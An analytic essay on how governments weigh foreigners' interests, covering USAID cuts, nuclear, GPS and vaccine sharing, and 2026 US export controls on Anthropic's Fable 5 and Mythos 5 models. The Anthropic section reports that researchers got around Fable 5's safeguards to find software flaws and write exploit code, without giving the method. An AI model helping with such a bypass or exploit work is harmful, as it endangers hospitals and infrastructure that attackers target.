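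*Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children whose parents blame their deaths on the loss of American-funded services, including a ten-year-old Nigerian boy who died of an asthma attack. *What to know about USAID* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports deaths of mothers and babies in Nepal after prenatal programmes closed, and of children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food and nutrition programmes. These cases contradict the claim that nobody died, but they don't show how many people did. Many of the workers who recorded deaths also lost their jobs because of the cuts.

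Reason cites one measured figure that supports the opposing view. Egypt recorded fewer deaths in May 2025 than in May 2024. But Egypt is a middle-income country where some American money was still being spent, so we can infer very little about Somalia from a single month of Egyptian data.

Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?* (2026) describes the death toll as "Fewer than academics imagine, but more than Elon Musk will admit". That seems right. Given the HIV data, a million deaths in the first year looks unlikely, but tens or hundreds of thousands are plausible. The number could grow a lot if prevention and food programmes do not recover.

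### What replaced USAID's health work

In September 2025 the State Department published its *America First Global Health Strategy*. It replaces many grants to charities with agreements between the United States and each recipient government. By August 2026 there were 34 agreements, worth about $24 billion up to 2030. The United States is to pay around $14 billion and the recipients must provide close to $10 billion.

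There is a reasonable case for this, because health systems that depend on foreign charities are fragile, as the 2025 cuts showed. Kapila, a self-described multilateralist, also thinks the agreements might give countries more control over their own programmes. But the United States asks for more than money. According to i-Base's *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, recipients commit long-term to supplying citizens' health records and other data, and favour American businesses in commercial contracts. The health data could help detect outbreaks that threaten Americans.

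Some governments have resisted. A Kenyan court suspended Kenya's agreement within days of its signing. Zimbabwe and Zambia also backed away. In Zambia, the health talks had become tied to American access to copper and cobalt. Guinea signed an agreement on minerals shortly before one on health. In June 2026 the United States began to wind down its HIV programme in South Africa, saying that the country had not met American policy demands.

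In these agreements, as in the aid deals that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe, a donor pays for a concession, but here the recipient starts from a weaker position. A government that refuses may lose treatment that its citizens already receive, whereas refusing a new grant would leave it no worse off. Suppose a health minister would want $200 million a year in new money before handing over patients' records. If refusing means losing $150 million a year of existing HIV funding, the minister may hand them over for only $50 million a year in new money. The donor can get the concession for less new money because it has shown that it is willing to withdraw aid.

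Patients can lose out even when both governments are satisfied with an agreement. Kapila found that the available texts of the agreements hardly mention the groups most at risk of HIV, such as sex workers and men who have sex with men. Many recipient governments prosecute these people and are unlikely to insist on including them.

### Had foreigners ever counted for much?

The cuts might have revealed that the United States had never given much weight to foreigners' interests. Or a single administration that gave those interests little weight might have cut aid even though Congress and the public wanted to be more generous.

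Congress's behaviour supports a bit of each. It kept about 94% of the previous year's global health budget, rejecting a cut of more than 60%, and had also protected PEPFAR from the July rescission. Yet it gave up $8 billion of other aid and let the administration close an agency that existed under laws Congress had passed. Polls show a similar pattern, in that many Americans favour aid but few pay attention to it. Members of Congress seem to give some weight to foreigners, especially those whom cheap medicine keeps alive, but not enough to fight the president over them.

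The administration itself seems to give foreigners' lives much less weight. Regulators will spend around $10 million to save one American. An official who accepted the figure of $3,457 per life and still cancelled the health programmes would therefore be valuing a foreigner's life at less than 1/2,800 of an American's. Officials could reply that they did not accept the figure because they thought USAID wasted its money.

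That reply would be stronger if they had checked which programmes worked. The health and humanitarian cuts proposed for 2026 were together worth only about 0.2% of federal spending, so waiting a few months to find out would have cost taxpayers very little. Loftus, a doctor in East Africa who considers the estimates of millions of deaths exaggerated, says in *How Many People Did DOGE Really Kill?* that there has never been any evidence that DOGE tried to contact an aid recipient. Someone who cared even slightly about the patients would have wanted to know whether the drugs were reaching them. But the administration did restore much HIV treatment, which suggests that it either had some concern for the patients or feared being blamed for their deaths.

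Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less when the United States withdrew, which makes it harder to attribute all the cuts to Trump. If Europe and Japan had been holding back because they expected others to pay, they should have given more. Other donors' combined funding for HIV stayed flat, so it did not replace the $2.1 billion that the United States had stopped paying.

Not every donor cut its aid. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Luxembourg raised theirs in 2025 and remained the only donors above the UN's target of 0.7% of national income. Spain raised its aid by 10.7%. In the June projections, 17 donors give more in 2026, but their increases total $0.7 billion, compared with $12 billion in cuts by the others.

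One administration caused most of the fall in aid in 2025, but the low priority given to aid, which made the fall possible, was much more widespread. Aid budgets had stayed fairly stable for decades partly out of habit. Once a government was willing to break that habit, few people with power over the budget cared enough about foreigners to stop the cuts.

### Seven weeks

Rubio announced the cancellations 49 days after Trump ordered the pause. Britain's cut was also large, but it was to take effect over two years, which gave organisations some time to plan. A former USAID employee in Zambia told Capital & Main that the agency had intended to hand HIV work to local governments gradually. The stop-work order prevented that gradual handover.

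The administration could move this fast because it controlled the payments, the staff and the contracts. Its opponents had to go to court. A charity that could not pay its nurses in February gained little from a ruling in August, since even a win would not have brought the nurses back.

Aid that donors had pledged through international banks held up much better. Core funding for UN bodies, much of which depends on yearly decisions, fell by 27% in 2025, while core support for the World Bank rose by 6.4% because donors were still paying instalments promised in earlier years. But these promises only delay a cut, and the OECD expects World Bank funding to fall by 6.3% in 2026.

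Restarting programmes takes longer than stopping them. DevelopmentAid's *One year on* reports that USAID's payments fell by 23% in fiscal 2025, while new commitments fell by 43%, from $35.4 billion to $20.3 billion. Between 21 January and the end of September, the United States made only one new award of more than $2 million from its main disaster relief account. The Center for Global Development cites internal estimates that closing USAID may cost $6 billion.

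A government could withdraw AI from foreigners even faster. When the money stopped in January 2025, some HIV clinics could keep treating patients for a while with the drugs they had in stock. A clinic that relied on a model in an American data centre would have no such reserve unless it had also downloaded an open-weight model and had the hardware to run it.

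## How did governments share earlier technologies that they controlled?

People have depended on foreign governments for technology as well as money. A few governments could largely decide who abroad got access to atomic energy, satellite navigation and Covid-19 vaccines, and when.

### Atomic energy: a partnership that ended in 1946

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out how to build a uranium bomb, and within weeks Britain became the first state to decide to acquire one. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how the British, who thought they were ahead, showed little interest when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American project had overtaken theirs. Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans no longer saw much reason to let British scientists join.

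The U.S. and U.K. governments pooled their work on the atomic bomb in August 1943. Under their *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and the U.S. president would decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits after the war. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this promise.

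Congress did not know the terms of the Quebec Agreement when it took control of atomic technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new government commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and banned its export. The Act, which made no exception for Britain, also barred any exchange of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

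Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested that Britain had given up its own wartime atomic work and was entitled to American help. President Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science, not the designs of plants. Attlee also complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less over information that would benefit Britain. This account comes from *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy.

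The ore gave Britain some bargaining power. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and no longer needed British consent to use the bomb, while Britain got information in nine agreed areas. Arneson admitted that the Americans shared less than the British wanted, but Britain had little left to trade once it had given up the ore.

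Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, helped by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for it at the American weapons laboratory. His exposure in 1950 made Americans even less willing to share with Britain, where he then worked. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The United States agreed to full cooperation only in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik satellites had made Americans feel vulnerable and Britain had shown that it could build advanced weapons without American help. President Eisenhower had already called his country's treatment of the British "foolish and stupid", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

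### Atoms for Peace and its conditions

In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic energy should benefit all mankind, and proposed an international agency to promote its peaceful use. The next year he signed a law allowing American technicians to help friendly nations build reactors (Eisenhower, 1954, *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*). Many governments wanted reactors for electricity, medicine, research or prestige.

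The Atoms for Peace programme had several purposes. The U.S. State Department and Atomic Energy Commission's then-secret *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) lists keeping American leadership, forestalling Soviet success and securing access to foreign uranium, as well as helping other countries to develop atomic energy. When the National Security Council discussed the programme in 1955, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried about how the United States would look if its offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, was more concerned about the recipients, and thought it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that could not yet use it.

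By early 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 agreements with other countries. It had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels reactors and some bombs, for use abroad, and had committed about 11,200 kilograms of it. But it had not yet shipped a large amount to any one country. Industrial countries were expected to pay for their own power reactors, while poorer ones mostly got training and help with research.

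The agreement with Israel shows what recipients had to accept. Under the *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1955), the United States would lease Israel uranium fuel enriched to no more than 20% and containing up to six kilograms of uranium-235. That was too little, and too dilute, for a bomb. Israel had to return used fuel, let American representatives observe the reactor on request and promise not to use anything it received for military purposes. These conditions covered only what the United States supplied. Israel later obtained a larger reactor from France, and that reactor is widely believed to have produced the plutonium for Israel's nuclear weapons.

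India also promised to use foreign help peacefully. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on condition that India use the products only for peaceful purposes, according to Abraham and Ramana. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful.

Supplier countries responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by agreeing on stricter export guidelines, and Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978, as ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test May 1974* (2015) recounts. To cooperate with the United States now, countries without recognised nuclear weapons must accept permanent safeguards and get American approval before reprocessing the fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025). The United States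 can also demand its material back if they test a bomb. So countries that had never broken a promise faced tougher terms because of India's test. In 2006, when American officials wanted India as a counterweight to China, Congress exempted cooperation with India itself from some of the requirements.

### GPS: a military system that anyone could use

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide its own forces. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates its own location from the signals of at least four satellites. The receiver sends nothing back, so a billion people can use the signal without making it worse for anyone else.

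In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Reagan administration then promised that civil aircraft from every country could use GPS for free once it was ready. Ships, surveyors and farmers abroad could also use it, but foreign armies could too.

The military therefore added errors to the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilians could locate themselves to within about 100 metres, while American forces used a more accurate encrypted signal. President Clinton ended the practice at midnight on 1 May 2000, six years before the deadline he had set in 1996. *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000) said that civilian positions would be up to ten times more accurate.

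By then the errors protected the United States less than before. Ground stations at known locations could measure the errors and broadcast corrections, and the US Coast Guard itself ran such a service. According to Lopez, an aviation journalist, the military had also developed ways to deny the signal in one region while leaving it on elsewhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites that could not degrade the public signal. *Selective Availability*, an official American explanation, notes that this decision removed an uncertainty that had worried civilian users around the world.

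The United States needed the GPS satellites for its own forces, so letting foreigners receive the signal added almost nothing to the cost. It also gained from foreign use. The *GPS SA Factsheet* attributes GPS's position as the global standard to the decision to give away both the signal and the receiver specifications. American companies could then sell receivers everywhere. A government that placed no weight on foreigners' welfare could have made the same choice, although foreigners have gained enormously from it.

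Foreigners could use GPS for free, but it remained under the control of the US military, unlike Intelsat, a satellite communications network that many countries owned together. The European Union and China each spent billions building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, partly because they did not want to rely on a signal that another government could deny them.

### Covid-19 vaccines: citizens first

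In 2020 rich governments ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that by mid-November governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's population. These orders helped everyone by paying for factories and trials. But manufacturers could not make enough for the whole world at once, and countries that had paid early got doses first.

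Governments also restricted exports of Covid-19 vaccines. The United States made manufacturers fill its own orders first, so almost no American-made doses went abroad in the first months of 2021. In January the European Union began requiring companies to get permission to export, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia. Europe still exported a large share of the doses it made. India had already sent more than 60 million doses abroad, but it largely stopped exports that spring when a huge wave of infections began at home.

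India's decision badly hurt COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries, because its main early supplier was an Indian manufacturer. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

Most donations started only after donors had vaccinated many of their own people. The United States began vaccinating in December 2020. In March it lent Mexico and Canada about four million doses of a vaccine that American regulators had not authorised. In June, when 63% of American adults had received at least one dose, it announced where its first large donation would go. Britain also began vaccinating in December, but its first donated doses left in late July, when about 70% of British adults had had two doses. That autumn, rich countries began giving boosters while most people in poor countries were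 still waiting for a first dose.

### How many deaths could sharing have prevented?

In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in 152 countries. Their model divides each country's population by age and tracks how people become infected, recover or die. They fitted it to estimates of actual infections and deaths, then changed who received vaccines during 2021 while keeping the world's total supply the same.

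In the full-sharing scenario, countries pool every vaccine dose from the start of 2021 and divide them according to how many people in each country are still unvaccinated. With no other change in policy or behaviour, this would have prevented 296 million infections and 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and about 25% in lower-middle-income ones, but risen by 22% in high-income ones. If rich countries had waited to share until they had offered everyone at home two doses, sharing would have done much less good, because many people in poor countries would already have caught the virus.

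We can use these results to estimate roughly how much a government would have had to care about foreigners to choose full sharing. Suppose high-income countries had about two million Covid deaths in the period. A 22% rise would be 440,000 more deaths, so sharing would have prevented about 1.74 million elsewhere. If every death counts as an equal loss of wellbeing, rich governments should choose full sharing only if their *w* is above about 0.25. A government with a *w* barely above zero would give away doses that its citizens no longer need. The timing of the donations is consistent with a *w* between these two values, though governments may also have feared that voters would punish them for sharing too early.

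Moore and colleagues also simulated rich countries keeping restrictions for longer to make up for having fewer vaccines. The world's death rate then fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000, nearly three times the improvement from sharing alone. This result is less certain because real variants arise partly by chance, whereas in the model they appear once enough people worldwide have been infected, so fewer infections prevent the Delta variant from emerging. Moore and colleagues also assumed that poor countries could have delivered the extra doses and that people would have accepted them, which was often untrue.

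Making more vaccine doses would have reduced the conflict between citizens and foreigners. Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023), in *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access*, found that sharing the existing supply equally would not have stopped the pandemic. They found that vaccinating 60% more people would have stopped it under the actual distribution, and 32% more under an equal one.

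One way to make more doses was to share the knowledge behind the vaccines, since any number of factories could use it at once. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid products. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted, and members agreed on a much narrower measure only in June 2022, when doses were no longer scarce. Opponents argued that a waiver would weaken the incentive to develop vaccines and that new factories would need technical help as well as patents. Both arguments have some force, but the companies and their home countries also stood to lose sales.

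### Where AI fits

Four features help explain why governments treated these technologies differently. The table separates nuclear knowledge from nuclear fuel. It also separates access to a model in its owner's data centre from a published copy of the model's weights.

| Technology | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Military risk | Cost of an extra user | Owner's advantage from foreign use |
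|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon designs | No | Very high | Almost nothing | Small, except with close allies |
| Reactor fuel | Yes | Lower if weakly enriched | High | Influence and access to uranium |
| Public GPS signal | No | Moderate | Almost nothing | A global standard and sales of receivers |
| Vaccine doses in early 2021 | Yes | Very low | A few dollars, plus a delay for a citizen | Fewer infections abroad, and goodwill |
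| AI model in the owner's data centre | Yes, while chips are scarce | Depends on the model, but the owner can block users | Computing power | Revenue and influence |
| Published AI weights | No | Depends on the model, and the owner cannot recall copies | Almost nothing to the owner | Wider adoption, but less direct revenue |

Nuclear designs cost almost nothing to copy, yet the United States guarded them more closely than anything else in the table. So governments won't necessarily share AI weights with foreigners just because copying them costs little. If a model could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, a government may treat its weights like a weapon design, even if most foreigners would use the model for harmless tasks such as homework.

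An owner that provides access to a model through a data centre can allow most uses while blocking the dangerous ones, as the United States did with nuclear technology when it supplied weakly enriched uranium. The owner can also cut off particular users, much as the military can deny GPS in one region. But safe and dangerous uses are harder to separate with AI. A hospital's engineers need a model that can find software flaws so they can fix them, and an attacker can use the same ability to break in. A government that cannot tell the engineers from the attacker may restrict foreigners in general, as the United States did with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

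Running a model ties up scarce chips, so sharing access to one is more like distributing vaccines. Chips are easier to share in one way, because they can be reused. A data centre that is busy during the American day could serve people in India at night. But a person needs only a few doses of a vaccine, and rich countries eventually had more than they could use, whereas a company may always find more work for AI. If citizens' demand for computing power keeps growing as fast as the supply, a government that puts them first may never have much left over for foreigners.

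## How has the United States treated foreigners as it took more control of AI?

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had given selected organisations a model called Mythos through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Mythos finds flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, and the organisations used it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. They included healthcare, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Anthropic chose the participants at first, but by July the White House was choosing them.

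### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

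The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law can apply inside the country because it treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country, though permanent residents normally count as Americans under these rules. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

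Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The government gave no details of the danger in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it says the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

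The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and federal agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the export controls altogether.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | People worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
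| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | People worldwide | US organisations the government had approved |

The approval of 26 June also covered those institutions' non-American staff, according to *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026). If that is right, access to Mythos 5 now depended more on the employer's nationality than on the employee's, and a German engineer could use it at an American bank but not at a German one.

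To end the dispute, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It promised American agencies early access to its most capable models, reports on misuse, and computing power for their tests. It announced no matching promises to other governments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the review had served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", in a post quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

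### Allies wait for access

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies when the G7 leaders met in France in mid-June. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The official added, "It's America making sure the technology is protected."

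Other officials seemed more flexible. Diplomats told Reuters that several countries had talked to Lutnick at the summit about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One said the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters a lot to foreigners, because the government of a partner country can decide that a children's hospital needs the model. If the partners are companies instead, the hospital needs Washington's approval and probably has nobody there to argue for it.

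*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States had swung between export controls and wider access for allies by the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate Mythos at first, and European Union institutions had openly demanded access.

Later that month CNBC reported that partners in both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Within three weeks of lifting the formal controls on 30 June, the government had more say over individual users than before the controls began. Even American companies struggled to understand the system, judging by The Information's *Confusion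 Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Leading American developers had let it do so before release, and it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, which had never happened with an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access.

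The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

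About two weeks later the administration reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. American developers could again give the institute models before release. This access helps Britain learn what a model can do, but it doesn't give British hospitals or power companies a model to defend themselves with. The American framework for frontier models was still secret in October, so an ally could not know whether the next request would last longer.

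### What security explains

The government had a serious reason to be careful. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software can help an attacker shut down a hospital, and a developer that has released it to hundreds of millions of people can't be sure who is using it. Anthropic itself had called the first Mythos too dangerous to release broadly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's remark that if a company keeps calling its product a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

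Withholding such a model can also protect foreigners. Criminals attack hospitals in many countries, and a hospital in a poor country may have no staff who can stop them. Whether foreigners gain depends on how much the model would add to what attackers and defenders already have. Suppose foreign access to the model would let defenders prevent 60 units of harm to foreigners but let attackers cause an additional 100 units. Withholding it then leaves foreigners 40 units better off. But if attackers can already do most of that damage with other models, and this one would add only 30 units, withholding it leaves foreigners 30 units worse off.

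Mythos 5 and Fable 5 probably fall on different sides of that line. In July's simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models, so attackers would have gained a lot from Mythos 5 without safeguards, at least that summer. If Anthropic's tests were right, the known way around Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Officials may have feared that somebody would find a better way, but that fear applies to every model, which is why Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

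It is harder to explain why the order singled out foreigners. An American criminal could have used Fable 5 as easily as a Russian one, and a French nurse was no threat. One possible explanation is that export controls let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access quickly, whereas the government had no obvious power to recall a model from Americans. Politico reported that officials had also asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 off the market voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If they wanted nobody to use the model, they may have restricted foreigners because they had no other rule to use.

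That explanation works less well for Mythos 5 after 26 June, because by then the government was choosing particular users and it chose American ones. It could defend this on security grounds, since it can inspect an American company, prosecute its staff and reach its managers at any hour in an emergency. The first versions of Mythos had also found flaws in classified American systems within hours, so officials had good reason to fix those flaws before more people had the model. But neither point shows that a British water company was a greater risk than each of the 100 American institutions.

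Other critics objected mainly that the policy was bad for Americans. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, pointed out that it favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from American models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home because of the order. Anthropic objected to the evidence, the process and the effect on the industry, but did not argue that foreigners had an equal claim to the model.

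### A dispute about spying on Americans

American agencies were also interested in using these models on foreigners. By July the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was among those testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. The earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over the terms on which the military could use AI for surveillance.

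Claude had been running on the military's classified systems under a contract that already included limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After Amodei refused to drop those two limits, Trump ordered every federal agency in February to stop using Anthropic's models. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that by June the government had been "slapped down" over its attempted ban, and agencies were asking the White House how they could use Mythos. The separate dispute over the supply chain label continued.

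Foreigners were almost absent from the argument about surveillance. In its lawsuit, Anthropic described its limit as one on "surveillance of Americans en masse", according to Lawfare, where one supporter of the lawsuit told the company that its limits needed refinement. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no further limit was necessary because law and policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, Just Security reported. American law permits a good deal of mass surveillance of foreigners abroad, so he could not have given the same answer about them.

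OpenAI's contract has the same gap. The original February version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". In March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with data bought from commercial brokers. That ban doesn't cover a broker's data on a Brazilian's movements.

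Other parts of the agreement may do more for foreigners. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The NSA does much of the country's spying on foreigners, so this exclusion protects them, even though its drafters probably had Americans in mind. OpenAI also says that the contract fixes today's surveillance and weapons rules as the standard, so a later president could not loosen the limits on its models just by changing a policy. But the NSA and OpenAI could sign a new agreement at any time, and foreigners would have no say in it.

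### What American law permits abroad

Two legal authorities allow most of this surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of particular foreigners outside the United States, often from American technology companies, without a warrant for each person. A foreign official or businesswoman can be targeted if her messages are likely to contain foreign intelligence, even if she is not suspected of crime or terrorism. A special court approves the general procedures but does not decide whom the NSA targets.

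The NSA had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. That is about one in every 23,000 non-Americans, though the NSA also collects the messages of targets' friends and colleagues.

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, allows US intelligence agencies to collect communications abroad in bulk, without naming a target. No court supervises this collection. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

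Until recently, ordinary Bahamians had some protection because nobody had time to listen to their calls. If they made a million two-minute calls a day, listening to every one would take more than 4,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An AI system could transcribe and summarise all the calls overnight, then pick out everyone who had criticised an American company. Far more people would have their conversations examined under the same legal rules.

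Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but surveillance continued because the court had already approved the programme's procedures. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the law before a new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the law.

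As Sledge's title suggests, critics attack Section 702 as a power to spy on Americans, even though only foreigners can be its targets. The programme also collects the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI has searched these messages millions of times. Just Security's analysis of AI also focuses on Americans. It warns that AI could greatly increase the number of foreign targets, which it treats as a danger because the NSA would then collect more messages from Americans. The rules that AI might weaken include deleting Americans' data after five years and hiding their names in reports. A reform could fix these problems without giving foreigners any more protection.

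### The case for protecting foreigners, and the replies

Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, made the fullest objection to the OpenAI contract in March. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026), she argued that if the constitution protects only domestic communications, everyone else becomes a legitimate target of mass surveillance by AI. She also doubted that contracts would restrain the military, and wanted binding international rules that allow national security exceptions only for self-defence.

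Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* makes a similar complaint about the companies, which sell to consumers worldwide and would not dare to publish a privacy policy that protected only their American customers.

A common reply is that a person's own government can do the most to her with what it learns about her. The FBI can arrest an American for something in her messages, but it can't easily arrest a farmer in Peru, so a democracy has special reasons to restrain surveillance at home. Spying abroad can also prevent terrorist attacks and warn of wars, which often saves foreigners' lives. These reasons make Amodei's support for lawful foreign intelligence easy to understand.

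These are good reasons for having different rules, but they do little to justify having almost no rule on bulk surveillance abroad. The United States can kill a foreigner with a drone, freeze his bank account or pass his messages to a government that will arrest him. A dissident in a country allied with Washington may be in danger even if the farmer in Peru is safe. Reading a suspected bomb-maker's messages also doesn't require recording a whole country's calls.

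A rule based on nationality may also be hard for an AI to apply. Amodei has said that a model given a pile of data can't determine whether the data came from Americans or foreigners, or how the government obtained it. If so, a developer could more reliably train a model to refuse mass analysis of anyone's private messages than to refuse only when the messages are Americans'. The broader refusal would also protect foreigners, but a government would probably resist it because it would block foreign intelligence work the government considers lawful and important.

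Companies can forbid uses of their technology that the law allows. Microsoft ended parts of a contract with Israel's defence ministry after the Israeli military had used its cloud service to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls. Neither the customer nor most of the people under surveillance were American, so American law on domestic spying gave Microsoft little reason to act. But Microsoft was refusing a foreign government, and refusing its own would have been much harder, as Anthropic discovered.

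### Legal protections that reach foreigners

The laws of war protect civilians equally whatever their nationality, including those in an enemy country. A commander must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions to spare them. An attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has never ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules most fully, but it accepts the basic principles as binding.

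The same duties apply if an AI suggests the target. During the dispute with the Pentagon, American forces in the Middle East apparently used Claude in a new offensive, according to Privacy International. A team with ten hours a day to check targets can spend an hour on each if humans propose ten, but only three minutes on each if an AI proposes 200. The law still requires the team to do what is feasible to verify each target, but three minutes may not be enough to discover that a warehouse is now a shelter. AI could also help by noticing signs of children in a building that tired analysts missed. Which effect is larger depends on how many extra attacks the commander orders with the time saved.

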